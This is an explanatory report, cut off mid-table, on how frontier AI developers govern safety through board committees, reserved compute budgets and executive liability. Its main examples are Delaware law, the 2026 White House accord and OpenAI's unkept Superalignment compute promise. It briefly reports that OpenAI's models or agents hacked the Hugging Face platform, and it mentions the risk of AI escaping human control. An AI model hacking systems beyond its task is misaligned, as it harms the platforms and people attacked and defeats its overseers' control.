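# Safety directors, ring-fenced safety budgets and executive liability at frontier AI developers

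## How boards, budgets and legal liability shape decisions in an AI company

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They earn money by releasing these models, some of which may be dangerous. Lawyers and AI policy researchers have proposed three ways to keep commercial interests from overriding safety: giving board members specific responsibility for safety, reserving money and computing power for safety work, and holding executives personally liable when they neglect safety. Each proposal would change an ordinary part of how a corporation is run.

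### One release decision

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets two capability thresholds in its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

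The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend deployment, more evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company, sits above the leadership. Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, executives brief this committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee oversees launches with the full board. The advisers can therefore delay a release only by persuading executives. Directors can overrule the executives but rely on them for much of what they know about the model.

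Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, must get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Marginal risk is roughly the danger a model adds to what already exists in the world. The Trust is a body of trustees who hold no company stock.

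The companies wrote these procedures themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary, and the policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Governments have begun to require similar documents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a safety document but leaves the developer to draft it, and OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet that requirement.

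If the model later causes harm, the victims will normally sue the company. Any damages come out of the company's assets and lower the value of its shares, and the people who approved the release will usually pay nothing.

### What a board does and who sits on it

Anthropic, like many large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* says a corporation is managed under the direction of its board, which normally acts by majority vote. The board sets long-term strategy, hires and fires the chief executive, and leaves daily business to managers. Directors may rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. This is sensible for routine matters such as payroll, but less reassuring when the officers want to release the product under review.

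A board committee consists of one or more directors and may exercise nearly all the board's powers, to the extent that a board resolution or the company's bylaws provide. A board could therefore lawfully give a safety committee the final decision on releases. If the board grants that power by resolution, it can ordinarily revoke it the same way. A power in the charter, the company's founding document, is harder to remove because stockholders generally have to vote on the change.

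Stockholders elect the directors, and in most cases the holders of a majority of the votes can remove any director without giving a reason. Directors cannot remove a fellow director, as a Delaware court reiterated in 2010, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. A chief executive who wants to remove a director must therefore persuade the stockholders or wait for the director's term to end. The charter can also let one class of stock elect particular directors, whom only that class can then remove without cause, and it can give some directors more votes than others. Both provisions could entrench a director responsible for safety.

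Venture capital firms are often the most influential stockholders in young companies. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how these firms insist on board seats to reduce the risk of their investment. Through the board, they can influence the budget, the choice of senior managers and the sale of the company.

Stock exchanges try to balance such interests with independent directors. The New York Stock Exchange's listing rules (NYSE, 2026) require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The board must find that each of them has no material relationship with the company. Anyone who, in the past three years, worked there or received more than $120,000 from it in a single year is disqualified, though directors' fees and certain deferred pay don't count toward that limit. But a large shareholding does not disqualify a director, because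 the exchange is concerned with independence from management. An investor with billions of dollars that depend on a fast launch can therefore qualify. To restrain growth pressure, independence has to mean having no job at the company and no material financial tie to it. The exchange also requires committees for audit, nominations and executive pay, but not for safety.

### Who can replace the board

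Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This form removes a constraint on directors of conventional Delaware companies, who may weigh outsiders' interests only where doing so also benefits stockholders financially, according to *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a client note from the law firm Cooley.

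Delaware law gives the public very little power to enforce the balance, however. Under Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The difference is large at the scale of AI developers. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and 2% of that is about $19 billion.

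Delaware's first ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation directors came on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a stockholder challenge to a financing deal that would raise some investors' stake in the company from about 25% to nearly 85%. The court dismissed the claims under a provision that protects informed, disinterested decisions unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" them. The plaintiffs argued mainly about stockholders' financial interests, so the court did not decide how the standard applies to a board that neglects its public purpose. Still, the standard is lenient and protects boards equally whether they favour profit or safety.

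Stockholders still elect the board of a public benefit corporation, and since 2020 a company has been able to give up that status without the supermajority vote Delaware once required. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic gave a related reason for setting up its trust, arguing that public benefit status permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it.

When a nonprofit controls an AI company, the company's investors cannot vote out the nonprofit's board, because nonprofits have no stockholders and their directors often choose their own successors. OpenAI had this structure when its board dismissed the chief executive in 2023.

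A controlling shareholder has the opposite effect, since one person or group can replace directors who resist. Delaware law counts a holder as controlling if it has a majority of the votes or the right to choose a majority of the board. A third of the votes can be enough when combined with equivalent managerial authority. The NYSE exempts companies with a majority holder from its rules on independent majorities and on nominating and pay committees, but still requires an audit committee. Anthropic has applied to list on Nasdaq and classes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Its trust elects most of the directors, while an entity owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

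### Why executives rarely pay

Limited liability can make a risky release worthwhile for stockholders even when the expected damage exceeds the gain. Under Delaware Code's *§ 102. Contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024), stockholders do not owe the company's debts unless the charter provides otherwise or their own conduct makes them liable. A hypothetical company worth $900 billion could earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a model early, with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the gain. But stockholders cannot lose more than the $900 billion their shares are worth, so their expected loss is $0.9 billion, well below the $5 billion gain.

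Executives who own stock share that protection, and they have further protection as managers. Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule, under which judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide for companies, calls this rule the centrepiece of Delaware's corporate law. A court will usually find a breach of the duty of care only for gross negligence, which means a drastic departure from what a careful director would do.

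Even then, a director may owe nothing, because a company's charter can shield directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most public companies have adopted such a clause, according to H2O's *DGCL § 102(b)(7) Exculpation* (2024), part of an online law casebook. Officers can have similar protection, except against claims by the company or on its behalf. No clause can excuse disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law. This exception matters for safety because the duty of loyalty includes the duty of oversight, which requires setting up and heeding a system for reporting serious risks to the board.

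Those rules deal with claims by the company and its stockholders. Regulators, prosecutors and injured outsiders can sometimes pursue an executive directly, which makes the company's promise to cover costs important. Delaware lets a company pay an executive's legal fees, fines and judgments if the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was not against the company's interests. In a criminal case, the executive must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. The company may advance legal fees if the executive promises to repay them should he or she turn out not to qualify. When the company itself sues, it can cover the executive's expenses but not the judgment.

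Directors' and officers' insurance fills much of that gap, since a company may insure its people even against liabilities it could not lawfully cover itself. If the company owns the insurer, however, the policy must generally exclude deliberate crime and fraud once a court has established them in a final ruling. An executive who released a dangerous model hastily but in good faith would probably lose their job and reputation long before losing any money.

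### Where growth pressure comes from

Growth pressure is the push to release and expand faster, and its most obvious source is investors. Both leading American developers filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Investors who buy at such prices are paying for years of further growth.

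The developers have also promised to spend heavily on compute, the computing capacity used to train, study and run models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, which is about twelve years of revenue at the rate of $16.8 billion it earned in the third quarter of 2026. The pressure to release models quickly comes more from expectations than from need. Revenue had grown 45% in three months, and Mowshowitz still called this "not good growth". He also points out that the company was profitable and had $131 billion in hand, so it was not choosing between a quick release and bankruptcy.

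Competition adds to the pressure on AI companies. Fan and Nguyen trace the current race to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which drew over 100 million users in two months and led startups and their investors to compete with one another. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic believes it will lose to competitors unless it uses AI to speed up AI development, and that it will not slow down alone.

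The remaining sources are inside the company. Employees who hold stock gain when its value rises, so a long delay costs them money as well. Executive pay often works the same way. NYSE's guidance on long-term pay for chief executives lists company performance, shareholder returns, awards at comparable companies and past awards as factors for committees to consider, but does not list safety.

All of this can happen even when executives are aware of the danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the same filing that offered them shares.

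### What each tool would change

A safety director is a board member appointed specifically to oversee the safety of the company's products. A board safety committee is a group of directors with a written safety mandate, which sometimes includes the power to halt a release. Both tools address who makes decisions. In the release decision above, the executives who want to launch would answer to someone with a duty to ask about safety and perhaps the authority to refuse.

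A ring-fenced safety budget is money, staff or compute reserved for safety that managers cannot redirect. It affects both what decision-makers know and what they can fix. Directors cannot act on test results if nobody had the computing time to run the test, and demanding stronger safeguards achieves little if the people who would build them are working on the next product.

Personal liability means civil or criminal penalties for an individual executive or director, as distinct from company liability, where the company pays the damages or fines. It affects what decision-makers themselves stand to lose, but to have much effect it would have to overcome the charter clauses, indemnities and insurance that now absorb most of the cost.

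There are several kinds of evidence on whether these measures work. Proposals and legal theory can establish that a measure is lawful and explain how it might restrain a company, but not how often it would succeed. Statistical studies cover many firms, though in other industries, and their results are hard to interpret because firms choose their own directors, so a company with a strong board may have been careful to begin with. Natural experiments reduce this problem by comparing firms affected by a change in law or circumstance with firms that were not. But researchers still need outcomes common enough to count, such as product recalls or workplace injuries, and much of the worry about AI concerns disasters that are rare or have never happened.

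Case reports can show who knew what and when, because investigators of a plane crash or a mine explosion can often compel testimony and read internal messages. But investigators seldom examine companies that had equally weak boards and were lucky enough to avoid an accident. Company records, including charters, safety policies and share-offering documents, show what powers exist on paper. The offering documents deserve extra weight because false statements in them can lead to lawsuits. Company records reveal much less about how people use those powers. A committee that has never stopped a release, for example, may have had no reason to stop one, or may have been unable to do so in practice.

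## Proposals for safety directors and board safety committees

Most proposals for board oversight of AI safety borrow from the audit committee, the group of independent directors that checks a listed company's accounts. They would bring safety to the board's attention, but few specify who could stop a release or how directors who tried to stop one would be protected from removal.

### Borrowing from the audit committee

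Fan and Nguyen, two American law professors, want states to amend their corporate law to require AI startups to have a board AI safety committee. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI labs and the rest of the private sector. Because venture investors and founders tend to know one another, they suggest that the investors' trade association publish a list of willing candidates.

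The committee would monitor AI's risks and benefits to the company with help from in-house and outside experts. It would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and hold managers to the framework. Fan and Nguyen concede that this would take money that startups need to build models, but consider the danger serious enough to justify the expense.

The legal precedent they cite is a federal regulation that they say requires listed companies to have audit, nominating and pay committees, but the passage they quote only requires a company to "state whether or not" it has them. Stock exchange rules require the committees themselves, and federal law backs those rules for audit committees.

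Audit committees are still a useful model, partly because they have powers that Fan and Nguyen do not spell out for their proposed committee. Under federal rules, a listed company's audit committee directly hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, and it can engage its own advisers at the company's expense. But auditors have detailed accounting standards to check against, while AI developers have no equivalent standards for deciding when a model is safe enough to release.

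Fan and Nguyen do not say who could remove a committee member or whether the committee could halt a release. Since the committee would recommend its framework to the full board, the board would presumably make the final decision. The law would also leave out some companies. A rule for startups would not cover Google or Meta, and a state's corporate law governs only companies incorporated there. Companies can also reincorporate in another state, as Tesla did in 2024 when it moved from Delaware to Texas.

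In early 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society about 50 practices that labs might adopt, and 51 replied. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) reports that respondents, on average, agreed with each of the 50, including a board risk committee. Because they agreed so broadly, it is hard to tell how much they valued a committee compared with the other measures. The survey also predates the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, and it did not test whether such committees work.

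### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised to give a board committee this kind of role. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. The document is fewer than 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

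The AI safety accord signed by President Trump and six AI companies describes four layers of control. Company staff monitor models during training and use for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, such as hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment. An "independent committee of the board of directors" oversees the people doing this work and receives their reports, according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the committee must also ensure that the company fixes the problems found.

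The reporting line is the most useful part of the clause because directors who hear from safety staff and auditors do not have to rely on the chief executive's summary. That might have mattered at OpenAI. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times had just reported that concerns among OpenAI staff about cybersecurity went unheeded months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

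The clause does not define independence, set a minimum number of committee members or require any of them to understand AI. The committee must "ensure" that the company fixes problems, but the clause gives it no power to delay a release, order a test or dismiss anyone.

The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) add in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the measures in some form or had promised to. A company that falsely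 tells investors it has kept its promises may still face a lawsuit.

For two months the accord also had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the commitments:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team for safety monitoring, engage an outside auditor and announce a dated plan for technical controls |
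| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls and try to convene an independent board committee that will check compliance |

The promise about the board is the weakest of these. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the end of January. The minimum standards are due the same day, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A committee could therefore meet on time without an audit report and with standards only days old.

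At some signatories, the board also has much else to oversee. For example, xAI is now part of SpaceX, so its models and the rocket business are the responsibility of the same directors.

### The European code

The European Union deals with boards through a voluntary code attached to a binding law, the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks such as cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), but it does not require them to set up a board committee. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on how a company should organise itself.

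The code's safety chapter divides responsibility for severe risks among several levels of a company. It assigns oversight to the "management body in its supervisory function", which in an American company roughly means the board when it supervises executives. A company can meet this part of the code by giving the task to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Smaller companies can give it mainly to one director, which is the closest any of these schemes comes to a single safety director.

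Below the board, the executives who run research and products are responsible for managing the risks their work creates. An executive who does not run those activities supports and monitors the process. Internal auditors or outside assessors tell the board whether the system is adequate. The code separates these roles more precisely than the White House accord does. But an existing audit committee can take on the oversight role, so a company can follow the code without appointing a new director or anyone with a background in AI safety.

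ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as non-binding but the default way to show compliance with the Act. Developers that decline to sign must find another way to show that they comply, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

Enforcement of the EU AI Act has been stronger since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, adds that it can demand documents and order corrective measures. At the pace of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion. The company would owe that for breaching the Act, not for lacking a board committee, and its directors would not be personally liable for the fine.

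### Appointment, removal and the power to halt

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that independent committees are ineffective when they operate only at board level. His example is OpenAI. At the time, the company's leadership, which he takes to mean the chief executive, appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board. The board then relied on that group and the team beneath it for the information it needed to decide whether to overrule the chief executive.

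Caputo proposes protecting safety staff as well as directors. He models this on independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be dismissed only for cause. In an AI company, the board would have to ratify appointments to the safety groups, their members would be protected from removal, and separate funds would pay for their work. He accepts that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go towards beneficial products, and he thinks companies would still need outside regulation.

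| | Fan and Nguyen | White House accord | EU code | Caputo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Usual election of directors, with a public list of candidates | Not specified | Not specified | Board ratifies members of safety groups |
| Removal | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Protection for safety staff |
| Expertise | All three directors are AI safety experts | Not specified | No AI safety test for directors | Specialists in the safety groups |
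| Information | In-house and outside experts, periodic audits | Direct reports from control teams and auditors | Internal and, where appropriate, external assurance | Safety groups report directly to the board |
| Staff | No staff of its own specified | Internal team and external auditor | Management oversees resources for risk work | Safety groups with separate funds |
| Power to halt | Not specified | Not specified | Company must hold back if risk is unacceptable, but the committee has no separate veto | Board can overrule leadership |

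The gaps in the row on removal matter because even directors who cannot vote a colleague off the board can usually replace him or her on the committee by a simple majority. A company could prevent this by writing the committee's membership and powers into the corporate charter and letting a body with no financial interest elect the members. It could also stagger directors' terms. Delaware allows terms of up to three years on a staggered board, and stockholders can then remove a director only for cause unless the charter says otherwise. These protections are weaker where one person controls the stockholder vote, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, because that person can decline to re-elect the director when the term ends.

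A committee's power to halt could be either a right to stop a release or a requirement that the company get the committee's approval before releasing anything. If the committee is slow, divided or unaware of a problem, the launch goes ahead under a right to stop but waits under an approval rule. The approval rule is more protective, but a committee that meets once a quarter could delay even a harmless update. A company could limit such delays by requiring approval only for models above a set capability threshold.

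### What executives tell a strict board

Economists have long argued that the people who propose a decision should not be the ones who approve it. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) argued that managers should propose and carry out decisions, while the board approves and checks them. They expected outside directors to take this seriously because a reputation for good oversight is valuable to them elsewhere. A safety researcher on a board has such a reputation to protect, often among colleagues who care little about the share price. Under this theory, the White House accord covers only half of the board's job, because its committee checks the controls but doesn't approve releases.

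Strict oversight can also backfire. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive, and needs information from the chief executive to do either. Sharing that information brings better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere, so a chief executive may share less with a strict board.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive gains 2 from good advice and loses 20 from being overruled. If sharing information with a friendly board raises the chance of being overruled by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 1, so the chief executive shares. If sharing it with a strict board raises the chance by 30 points, the expected loss is 6, so the chief executive keeps quiet and the strict board knows less than the friendly one. Adams and Ferreira conclude that stockholders can sometimes do better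 with a board that is friendlier to management.

A safety committee seems especially exposed to this problem because it has little commercial advice to offer in return. But the argument is weaker when directors have other sources of information. A chief executive can't simply withhold an auditor's report that goes straight to the committee. Staff who owe their jobs to the chief executive may still soften what they write, as Caputo describes. Outside channels help a little. 高 reports that the Commission has set up a confidential tool for people who work with AI providers to report violations, although these reports go to the regulator, not the board.

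Requiring the committee's consent for a release also changes executives' incentives, because an executive who withholds test results delays his or her own product. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality will disclose everything when buyers assume the worst about anything missing. A safety committee could likewise treat a missing test as a failed one. Its members would have to know which tests to ask for, and they would need an auditor to confirm that the results are genuine.

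The case for a strict committee is therefore reasonable if the committee has its own sources of information and managers need something from it. If these conditions aren't met, Adams and Ferreira's warning fully applies, and a more independent committee could know less about the models than the one it replaced.

### Finding directors who are expert and independent

Some critics of these proposals doubt that enough qualified people are independent of the industry. Three experts at each of the accord's six signatories would be only 18 people, far fewer than the number of researchers who work on AI safety. But many of those who know the most advanced models best have worked for a developer and may still own its stock, and academics may depend on developers for grants or access to models.

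Fan and Nguyen suggest recruiting from AI labs, but a researcher employed by one developer could hardly sit on a rival's board and read its plans. American antitrust law also generally bars a director of one large company from being a director or officer of a competitor.

They ask for all three committee members to be AI safety experts, but the audit committee they cite as a precedent needs only one financial expert. Relaxing the requirement to one AI specialist and two directors experienced in another hazardous industry, such as aviation or nuclear power, would reduce the number of specialists needed at the six companies from 18 to six. The other two directors would depend more on the people who brief them, so the committee would need to choose and pay its own advisers.

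Companies can also reduce a new director's ties to them. The director could sell any stock in the developer before joining, take a fixed cash fee instead of shares and agree not to work for the company for several years after leaving the board. These steps would remove the most direct reason to favour a fast launch, though not friendships or the hope of future research funding.

### When the safety director is outvoted

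A lone safety director on a nine-member board will be outvoted whenever the other eight directors want to launch a model. The obvious remedy is to let the safety director or committee decide certain questions without the rest of the board. That power should be in the charter, because if it came from a board resolution, the majority could revoke it during the kind of dispute the committee exists to handle. The charter could require the committee's approval for the most dangerous models or give its members extra votes on those decisions.

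Three directors with such a power could also block a useful and safe product because they misread a test, and their colleagues could not correct them. A charter could reduce that risk by letting the committee impose a delay of, say, 60 days, after which the full board could overrule it only by a large majority and with written reasons. Executives would find it harder to rush a launch, and the committee could not hold up a product indefinitely on weak evidence.

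Even a safety director with one vote and no special powers has some leverage. Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for purposes reasonably related to their position, so a safety director could obtain test results and then warn the board in writing. If the other directors outvoted the safety director and approved a reckless launch, they would find it hard to claim later that they had not known of the danger. The warning would therefore put them at greater legal risk, because directors who consciously disregard signs of serious trouble breach their duty of oversight.

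Safety directors may not get their way even if they win a board vote. Caputo points out that OpenAI's directors voted to remove their chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of them were leaving the board.

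## Proposals to reserve money and compute for safety, and the record of past promises

Reserving resources in advance would spare safety staff from having to persuade executives each time they needed compute. Since 2023, researchers have asked developers to set aside amounts ranging from 5% of their compute to a third of their research budgets. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind, but people familiar with the team that expected to receive the resources have said the company did not keep it.

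### From a third of budgets to a fifth of compute

In October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. "Ethical use" could include checking a hiring tool for bias as well as preventing an AI system from escaping human control, so a company could reach a third by counting a wide range of work.

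Chips may also be scarcer than money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic that it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments and that demand has historically exceeded capacity. A well-funded safety team could still lack the compute for its experiments.

OpenAI had already promised compute in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" limited the promise to a share of what OpenAI had in 2023, so it did not cover compute secured later.

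Suppose a developer's capacity starts at 100 units and grows 2.5-fold a year. The table compares two readings of the promise with a true 20% share.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity (units) | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Safety share at a fixed 20 units each year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Safety share if 20 units are spread over four years | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
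| Units needed to keep safety at 20% | 20 | 50 | 125 | 313 |

By the fourth year, a true 20% share would provide almost 16 times as much compute as a fixed 20 units. The gap can grow even faster. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that the company's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that pace, a fixed amount that started as 20% of the total would fall to 5% within a year.

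A fixed amount can still be useful, since researchers can study some safety questions on small models, and 20 units provide as much computing in the fourth year as in the first. But testing the newest models tends to take more computing as the models grow.

### What OpenAI's team received

Less than a year after the announcement, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised compute. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more between budget rounds.

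One source said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years and still claimed to be on schedule.

The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after the board tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Another said it had existed from the start. The sources agreed that the team lost its only effective advocate when Ilya Sutskever, its co-leader and a member of that board, stopped working at the company.

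Jan Leike, the other co-leader, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining staff. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team's work into its broader research.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their stock. But Leike's public account supports theirs, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

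In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team, and that it was still upholding it. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the new team and dedicated the compute "to this effort". OpenAI's claim is also hard to disprove, because a company that can decide afterwards what counts as safety work can probably classify 20% of its compute that way.

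By August 2024, eight more safety researchers had left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike, including co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, says the company has since closed three more safety-focused teams: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. It says the last of these closed shortly before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. This is weaker evidence than Kahn's reporting, because the scorecard relies on a careers blog for the list and in one place dates all four closures to after the October 2025 restructuring, which cannot be right for Superalignment.

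Resources promised to a team are easy to lose when the team closes, though its work may continue. When Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to concentrate on testing models under development, which researchers who sit with product teams may be better placed to do.

A ring-fenced safety budget would have required OpenAI to state an amount for each year and to get approval for any cut from someone other than its executives, such as a board safety committee. The committee could also let product teams borrow chips that the safety researchers were not using, so that expensive equipment did not sit idle, provided that the researchers could reclaim them at short notice.

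### Why growth targets crowd out safety

Executives can give safety too little compute even if they aren't hostile to it. The standard economic explanation comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which deals with employees who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure.

In the simplest case, an employee divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and earns a fixed salary plus a bonus proportional to measured output. If the two tasks are equally tiring, any bonus, however small, draws effort away from the unmeasured task because only extra work on the measured one raises pay. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat salary can be better than a bonus when the unmeasured work is important and people will do a reasonable job without extra pay. A common example is teaching, where bonuses for test scores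 can crowd out curiosity and creative thinking.

Bonuses tied to products can give executives a reason to move compute away from safety research. Suppose an executive's bonus rises by $1,000 for each unit of compute used for a product and by nothing for each unit used for safety research. Moving 10 units from safety research to the product earns the executive $10,000. Halving the bonus rate halves that reward but still leaves a reason to move the compute. The product's revenue will also show up in the next quarterly results, but no record will show a disaster that safety research prevented.

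A company could weaken growth bonuses, but investors and rivals would still push for growth. It could also try to measure safety, although a bad measure may be worse than none. Holmström and Milgrom also considered assigning hard-to-measure tasks to different people and restricting what employees may do with their time. A ring-fenced safety budget applies both ideas to compute, since the executive with the growth target no longer decides how much compute safety work gets. NASA has tried something similar by funding a safety authority independently of the programmes it reviews.

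The theory does not predict how large the effect will be at an AI developer. Many researchers care about safety regardless of pay, which should offset some of the effect. Studies linking financial strain to workplace injuries test more directly whether pressure for results crowds out safety.

### Telling safety work from product work

Reserving a share of money or compute for safety gives companies a new incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety research. This is easy to do because much of their research improves both safety and the product. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do something dangerous and also makes it easier to sell. A company required to spend 20% on safety could count that training toward the requirement and leave its spending unchanged.

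*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes requiring developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group doubts that a regulator could reliably separate safety from capability research, so auditors would mainly check that developers had published the results and code produced with the safety compute. A developer that used this compute to improve its product would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors.

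However, if researchers have to publish their work, they may avoid testing a company's most advanced methods so as not to give them away. Their work would then be less relevant to the models that matter most. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to tolerate even if all of it went into capabilities. Auditors could approve exceptions for sensitive code, and the government would raise the share to 25% if the arrangement worked.

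Even then, the group assumes that the 25% would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on them. It presents its numbers as examples and developed the proposals in about a week. The numbers are a reasonable starting point for an experiment but not an estimate of how much safety research developers need.

### Logging and auditing compute

Outsiders cannot enforce a share of compute reserved for safety without knowing how developers use their compute. In November, the AI Futures Project argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) that developers should regularly report this use and let outside auditors check the reports. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

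A developer would first log every job that runs on its chips. The entry for a research job would include its owner, the type and number of chip-hours, the time, the code and data, and any AI agent that started it. For customer use, the log would also show which model ran and whether the output later fed into training. The developer would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as non-capability work. An auditor would verify the result.

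Dean and Larsen give an invented example of such a report:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
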